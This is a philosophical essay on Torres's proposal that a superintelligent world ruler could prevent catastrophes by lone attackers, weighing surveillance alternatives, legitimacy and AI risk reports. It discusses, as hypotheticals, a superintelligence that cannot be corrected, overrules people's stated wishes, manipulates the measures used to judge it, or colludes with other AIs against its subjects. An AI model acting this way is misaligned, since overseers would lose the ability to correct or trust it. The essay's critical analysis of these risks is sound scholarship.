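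Torres and Bostrom agree that a few people could ruin civilization with a weapon that was easy enough to use, and that ordinary policing could not stop them. Bostrom and van der Merwe describe a system run by people with the help of AI, but do not say whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers. Torres thinks states are becoming too weak to run such a system and recommends a supersingleton instead.

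Torres's best evidence here may be that some states are weaker than others. Bostrom and van der Merwe write that if a pathogen were easy to make, even one state's failure to watch its citizens would be unacceptable. Torres therefore doesn't need to show that every government is losing control. The example from Wittes and Blum also becomes more relevant, because an attacker could move to the country with the weakest police. But this argument supports some authority above the states, which wouldn't have to be a machine.

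### Alternatives that keep human government

Torres makes a strong claim in calling the supersingleton "the only plausible escape", since one plausible alternative would refute it. The alternative would not have to be certain to work, because Torres does not claim that the supersingleton is certain to work either.

If dangerous technologies were mapped before anyone developed them, governments could restrict a few lines of research and leave most people alone. Bostrom and van der Merwe recommend starting with biotechnology. Governments could give the Biological Weapons Convention the power to verify that its members comply, license some equipment, and confine DNA synthesis to a small number of closely watched providers. These measures need far fewer inspectors than a panopticon. But the map could be incomplete, or could guide attackers to the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom and van der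 Merwe also warn that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a time.

A universal surveillance system would take years to build, but the need for one could arise within days. Bostrom and van der Merwe imagine that scientists publish a new technique in synthetic biology, and two days later a blogger explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it switched off until it was needed, but a future ruler might switch it on for other reasons. Bostrom and van der Merwe call this danger "turnkey totalitarianism".

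Governments could also try to reduce the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom and van der Merwe object that halving this number would not halve the risk if any one attacker could succeed alone. Their objection is stronger when attacks are easier. If ten people each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and removing five of them only lowers it to 97%. If each has a 1% chance, removing five lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 9.6% to 4.9%, which is almost half. Deradicalization is therefore a useful partial remedy only while attacks remain difficult. It also conflicts with harsh surveillance, which could radicalize some of the people it is meant to stop.

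Tabarrok objects that a surveillance state would itself be a grave risk. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the size of the original danger. Suppose that attackers have a 1% chance each year of ending civilization, and that universal surveillance would cut this to 0.1% but add a 0.5% yearly chance of permanent tyranny. The combined risk would fall to about 0.6%, so surveillance would be worthwhile. If attackers had only a 0.2% chance without surveillance, the same system would raise the combined risk. Hanson raises a related concern with the legal saying "bad cases make bad law", meaning that extreme examples are a poor basis for general rules.

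Torres shares Tabarrok's distrust of a human surveillance state, so this objection refutes the claim only if free societies can also keep the danger from attackers low. A supersingleton would have to pass the same test, since it too could become a permanent tyranny.

Another approach is to build surveillance that officials cannot easily abuse. Bostrom and van der Merwe call this "structured transparency". The system would work only with permission from several independent parties, and would give officials only the specific information they needed. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who wrote about Bostrom's hypothesis in 2023, has proposed "provably beneficial surveillance", which people would not have to take on trust. Cryptography might make this possible for narrow tasks. For example, a computer could compare an encrypted DNA order with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences and reveal only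 whether they matched. Proving anything similar about a system that watched all human behaviour would be much harder, because nobody can define "suspicious" precisely enough.

This would ease the dilemma, since surveillance could be both effective and hard to misuse. It would not help a state that could not enforce its laws. Someone would still have to make every DNA company in every country use the system, although that would be easier than making 8 billion people wear cameras.

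In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose that states keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, much as they try to keep nuclear materials from terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips, prevent the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and have developers build in safeguards against misuse. Because few companies can make these chips, states could do much of this without watching the whole population.

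Existing governments could plausibly use the proposal to contain one dual-use technology, which makes "only" hard to defend for the near future. The proposal is less convincing as a permanent solution, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have copied it, and chip controls would not stop someone who already had a dangerous pathogen. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that might achieve it. A supersingleton would be the most complete form of that dominance, so governments that followed this strategy would probably try to stop anyone from building one.

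## Would government by a superintelligence work, and does that put the control problem first?

Torres wants a supersingleton that has the power to stop attackers everywhere and would not misuse the information this requires. Human states seem unable to provide both. Under a world government, an attacker would have no foreign country to hide in. A superintelligence could also examine far more evidence than any police force. In 2016, Torres quoted Yudkowsky's calculation that a mind a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. At that speed, one mind could review the 8 million daily false alarms from the earlier surveillance example in about 80 minutes, a job that would occupy 170,000 people.

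However, someone or something still has to arrest the suspect. Human officers could refuse orders or abuse their powers, which would bring back some of the weaknesses of human states. If machines made the arrests, no human would be able to refuse. The reading list for *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* includes a more extreme possibility, Persson and Savulescu's "God Machine". This imaginary computer monitors everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to do something gravely wrong. It would need no police, but nobody would be free to choose to commit a serious crime.

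In *Nautilus*, Torres drew on Plato's *Republic* to describe the ruler's character. Plato recommends government by philosophers who know what is good and do not crave power. If an algorithm governed like such a "Philosopher King", Torres wrote, people would not have to worry constantly about abuse of their data. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that no group of people has shown the knowledge and virtue that such schemes require. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge, but giving it the virtue is the control problem.

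Torres called the proposal "fantastical" and noted that even the justice system's current uses of AI are full of problems, but asked whether anyone had a better idea for saving the state system. In the interview, Torres and Danaher discussed whether giving up technology would be any less fantastical. Every country would have to give it up permanently, whereas people would have to build a friendly superintelligence only once. But an unfriendly superintelligence would probably cause a disaster, while a country that broke a ban on technology might not.

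### The post-singularity social contract

Torres's version of the social contract would presumably keep Hobbes's exchange of freedom for security and make a friendly superintelligence the authority. No human would come close to it in power.

Hobbes's own contract was also one-sided. His subjects agree with one another, and the sovereign cannot break the agreement because he is not a party to it. People could likewise agree among themselves on what kind of machine to build. Hobbes did allow subjects to stop obeying a ruler who could no longer protect them, but a supersingleton might fail to protect people and still be too strong to disobey. People would therefore have to build the terms of the contract into the machine's motives from the start.

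*Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes drafting a "Constitution for Superintelligence" and asks how such a document could influence what an AI does. The author does not want the constitution to rest purely on human interests unless there is an impartial justification. Torres defines the control problem in terms of human well-being, so the two proposals could produce different rulers. If the constitution gave great weight to animals, for example, the ruler might close every farm that raises them for meat.

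The people a supersingleton is meant to stop would certainly refuse to sign, and so would many others who did not want a machine to govern them. Existing states also rule people who never agreed to it, but those people can sometimes emigrate.

### Would a friendly ruler make mistakes?

Two years before the chapter appeared, Torres gave a reason to doubt that friendliness would be enough. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Torres added an "orthogonality thesis of fallibility", according to which higher intelligence is not strongly connected with avoiding errors. The evidence is that humans have the most developed neocortex of any animal, yet they caused climate change and invented most of the existential risks they now face. A friendly superintelligence might make an even larger mistake.

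This evidence is weaker than it looks. Climate change largely results from many people and governments pursuing their own interests, often with a good idea of the consequences, and a single ruler would not have that problem. Humans also do more damage than chimpanzees because they have more power, so we can infer little from the comparison about how often each would go wrong with equal power.

A defender of Torres can also reply that the ruler only has to be safer than the world it replaces. If humanity now faces a 1% risk of ruin each year, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. A ruler with a 0.1% yearly chance of a fatal mistake would raise this to about 90%. Over a thousand years at that rate, though, the chance of survival would fall to about 37%, so the ruler would have to become more reliable over time.

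### Could anyone correct it?

Torres worried in 2016 that even a benevolent world government, perhaps one that grew out of the United Nations, could fall into the hands of a demagogue and become a permanent tyranny. A demagogue could not seize a machine that no human could overpower, but nobody could correct its mistakes either, whereas voters can dismiss a human government that makes them. An off switch would help only if the right people controlled it.

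A permanent ruler might also preserve the moral errors of its makers. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, observe that an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery. They suggest having an AI do what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knows and could think as fast as it does. A ruler designed this way could improve its policies as it learned more. But it might also overrule people's actual requests because it judged that they would want something else if they were wiser, and they would have no way to check that judgment.

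The best hope may be a ruler that chooses to accept correction. Rost compares such a ruler to the Roman statesman Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Other Romans could have punished him for staying on, but people could not punish a superintelligence. Rost allows that it might still decide for itself that keeping people's trust was part of governing well. That would be reassuring only if people had good evidence about its motives.

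### Legitimacy and domination

Even a ruler that made no mistakes might have no right to rule. Rost examines a much more modest arrangement than a supersingleton, in which a superintelligence has a limited task, such as monitoring existential risks, while human governments keep their other powers and periodically decide whether to renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the machine tries to do its job. On four of six tests, the arrangement still has failures that come from the gap in ability between the machine and humans rather than from a particular design.

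Better institutions might fix two of the problems with government by a superintelligence. One is that the machine's powers would tend to grow, since it would outperform human officials at almost everything. The other is that a single machine would be a single point of failure. Rost thinks the remaining two problems require new political theory.

One problem is legitimacy. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it can be justified by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Better tools might let people see how a machine reasons, but Rost argues that people might still be unable to follow that reasoning. A superintelligent ruler that used only arguments humans could understand would lose much of the advantage that made it worth having.

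The other is domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, a slave with a kind master is unfree, and the subjects of a perfectly benevolent supersingleton would be too.

One reply is that people could judge the ruler by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority could be legitimate if obeying it helped people do what they already had good reason to do. On that view, they would need to know only its record. But fifty years of peace would be weak evidence that the ruler had achieved anything, because if the yearly risk of catastrophe were 1%, there would be a 61% chance of fifty peaceful years with no ruler at all. Rost adds that a superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it.

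Several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, and Rost thinks this could reduce domination and the danger of a single failure. They could still form a singleton if they made their final decisions together. But they might also agree to cheat their subjects, and to prevent that, people would have to solve the control problem for enough of them.

Torres could also answer that Rost's tests are too strict for an emergency, since people might reasonably prefer an illegitimate ruler to extinction. That answer works only if they have no third choice, which is doubtful given the measures human governments could take.

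### Is the reason for priority new?

Torres calls humanity's need for protection from its other technologies a "novel reason" to solve the control problem, but the idea that friendly AI could reduce other risks is older. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on the subject is titled *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that AI smarter than humans could help "avert long-term nuclear risks". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not reduce the dangers of superintelligence.

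The newer part of Torres's argument is the political claim that states are failing and that a friendly AI must take over their job. This is a stronger claim than that of earlier writers, who presented friendly AI as a source of protection, and it needs more support. If human governments could use a friendly AI to detect new diseases and design vaccines, for example, they might get much of the protection without giving up power.

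### Research first or build soon?

Putting the control problem first can conflict with building a superintelligence soon. Suppose that people could build one today with a 50% chance that it would be friendly. A friendly one would end all other existential risks, but an unfriendly one would destroy humanity. They could instead spend 30 years on research, but they would face a 1% risk of ruin in each of those years.

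They would survive the wait with probability 0.99^30, or about 0.74. If p is the chance of a friendly outcome now and q is the chance after the research, waiting gives a better chance of success if

0.74 × q > p.

When p is 50%, q has to be above about 68%. The result depends heavily on the yearly risk:

| Yearly risk of ruin | Chance of surviving 30 years | Chance of friendliness needed to justify waiting |
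|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 58% |
| 1% | 74% | 68% |
| 2% | 55% | 92% |
| 3% | 40% | impossible |

This is awkward for Torres, because the more dangerous the world is without a supersingleton, the less time there is to make one safe. If the chance of a friendly outcome today is about 50% and the yearly risk is above about 2.3%, waiting 30 years lowers that chance even if the research is certain to succeed. But a low chance of success now is a strong reason to wait. If it is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, the research has to raise it only to 14% to justify the same wait.

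The model also shows why work on control need not compete with ordinary safety measures. If better biosecurity cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the research would have to reach only 58% instead of 68%. The model leaves out the value of the 30 years themselves, which is a reason to wait, and the possibility that a less careful group would build a superintelligence in the meantime, which is a reason to hurry.

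People who believe they urgently need a friendly ruler also have a motive to believe that theirs is friendly. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the 2008 chapter, warns that mistakenly believing an AI will be friendly is an obvious path to catastrophe, while not knowing how to build a friendly AI need not be deadly if you recognize that you don't know how.

A catastrophe might also come before anyone can build a superintelligence, and Torres acknowledges in *Nautilus* that climate change could bring down civilization by then. This objection was stronger when superintelligence seemed further away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's AI models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July 2026, although the catastrophic risk from them was still low. AI that speeds up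 AI research could shorten the wait for a superintelligence, but that would leave people less time to solve the control problem.

### How close is a solution?

Recent evidence suggests that a solution good enough for a supersingleton is not close. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if the models did.

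Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

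A supersingleton could overpower everyone, so its safety could not depend on limits to its abilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. The 50% chance in the waiting model is therefore only an illustration, and the real chance for a superintelligence built with today's methods could be much lower.

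### Does alignment research make the world safer?

A more basic challenge to Torres's conclusion is that alignment research might increase the danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, largely shares Torres's fear of widely available destructive technology, but thinks the main problem is the power that a superintelligence would give people, whether or not the machine escaped control. A superintelligence might help someone find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill almost everyone.

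Nielsen argues that alignment research speeds up this process by making AI more attractive to customers. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It made ChatGPT much more polite and contributed to its success, which drew money and talent into a race towards superintelligence. Other people can then build systems without the safeguards, or remove the safeguards from existing ones. Nielsen cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars making an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

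Nielsen compares alignment to an Olympic swimmer's arm strength. The swimmer needs strong arms, but would eventually swim worse if they trained only their arms. Similarly, humanity may need aligned AI and still be less safe if researchers neglect defences and institutions.

Torres has an answer that many alignment researchers lack, because an aligned supersingleton would itself be the missing institution. Nielsen recognizes this exception, writing that other groups would build competing systems unless one organization with an aligned superintelligence rose to "totalitarian dominance". The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes made the related objection that if a singleton is coming, alignment is the goal. Nielsen replies that it is still only part of the goal, and that companies will pay for alignment anyway because it makes their products better, so an additional person would usually do more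 good by working on governance or defences.

This reply weakens Torres's inference that more people should work on solving the control problem, though it doesn't refute the claim that humanity needs a solution. The reply's weak point is its assumption that companies will supply the right kind of alignment. Companies have good commercial reasons to make an assistant that customers like, but much less reason to find out how to make a ruler that stays benevolent when nobody can correct it. Torres could reasonably want more people to work on the second problem.

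Even a complete technical solution to the control problem would leave a political problem. A method for making a machine do what its builders intend would also work for a dictator or a company that wanted to rule the world. Torres defines the control problem in terms of human well-being, so such a machine would not count as a solution, but someone would still have to make sure that the people who built the first superintelligence used the method for everyone's benefit.

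### Torres's later views

In 2016, Torres agreed with experts who considered superintelligence the greatest long-term threat to human survival, but has since become much more doubtful about the danger. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres is "quite skeptical" of the "AI doomer" stance and describes *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence could lead to catastrophe, as mostly science-fiction speculation. This makes the usual reason for working on the control problem less urgent. Torres's additional reason could still hold, but only if people could build a superintelligence in time to govern.

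Torres has also become a critic of longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a key moral priority. *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Danaylov, 2023) lists the dangers of radical longtermism among the topics of a two-hour interview. Torres (2025) explains that some longtermists estimate the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people, so they think losing those lives would be far worse than the deaths of the 8 billion people alive today.

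Torres instead holds, with some qualifications, the "equivalence view" that human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, murdering everyone would still be the worst possible catastrophe, so Torres has a strong reason to prevent it. But a disaster that killed 99% of people would be almost as bad. And there would be nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely decided not to have children, even if a superintelligence had persuaded them with good arguments.

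The change affects how much people should sacrifice for a supersingleton. Suppose that installing one would remove a 1% risk of extinction but start a war that killed 5% of the world's population. Installing the supersingleton would save 80 million of today's people on average and kill 400 million. On the equivalence view, the harm would far outweigh the benefit, but someone who counted 10^58 future lives would consider the benefit far greater.

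Torres also has a new reason to ask whom a "friendly" machine would serve. Some philosophers define "humanity" to include non-biological descendants, so they could say humanity had survived even if machines replaced *Homo sapiens*. A supersingleton that pursued the well-being of humanity in this broad sense might create such descendants, which Torres now opposes as "digital eugenics".

The 2025 paper does not mention the supersingleton, so Torres neither defends nor withdraws the proposal there. The biography on Danaylov's page still lists the work as a chapter on "algocracy", or government by algorithm. Torres could doubt that superintelligence is coming and still believe, without contradiction, that a friendly one would be the best available ruler.
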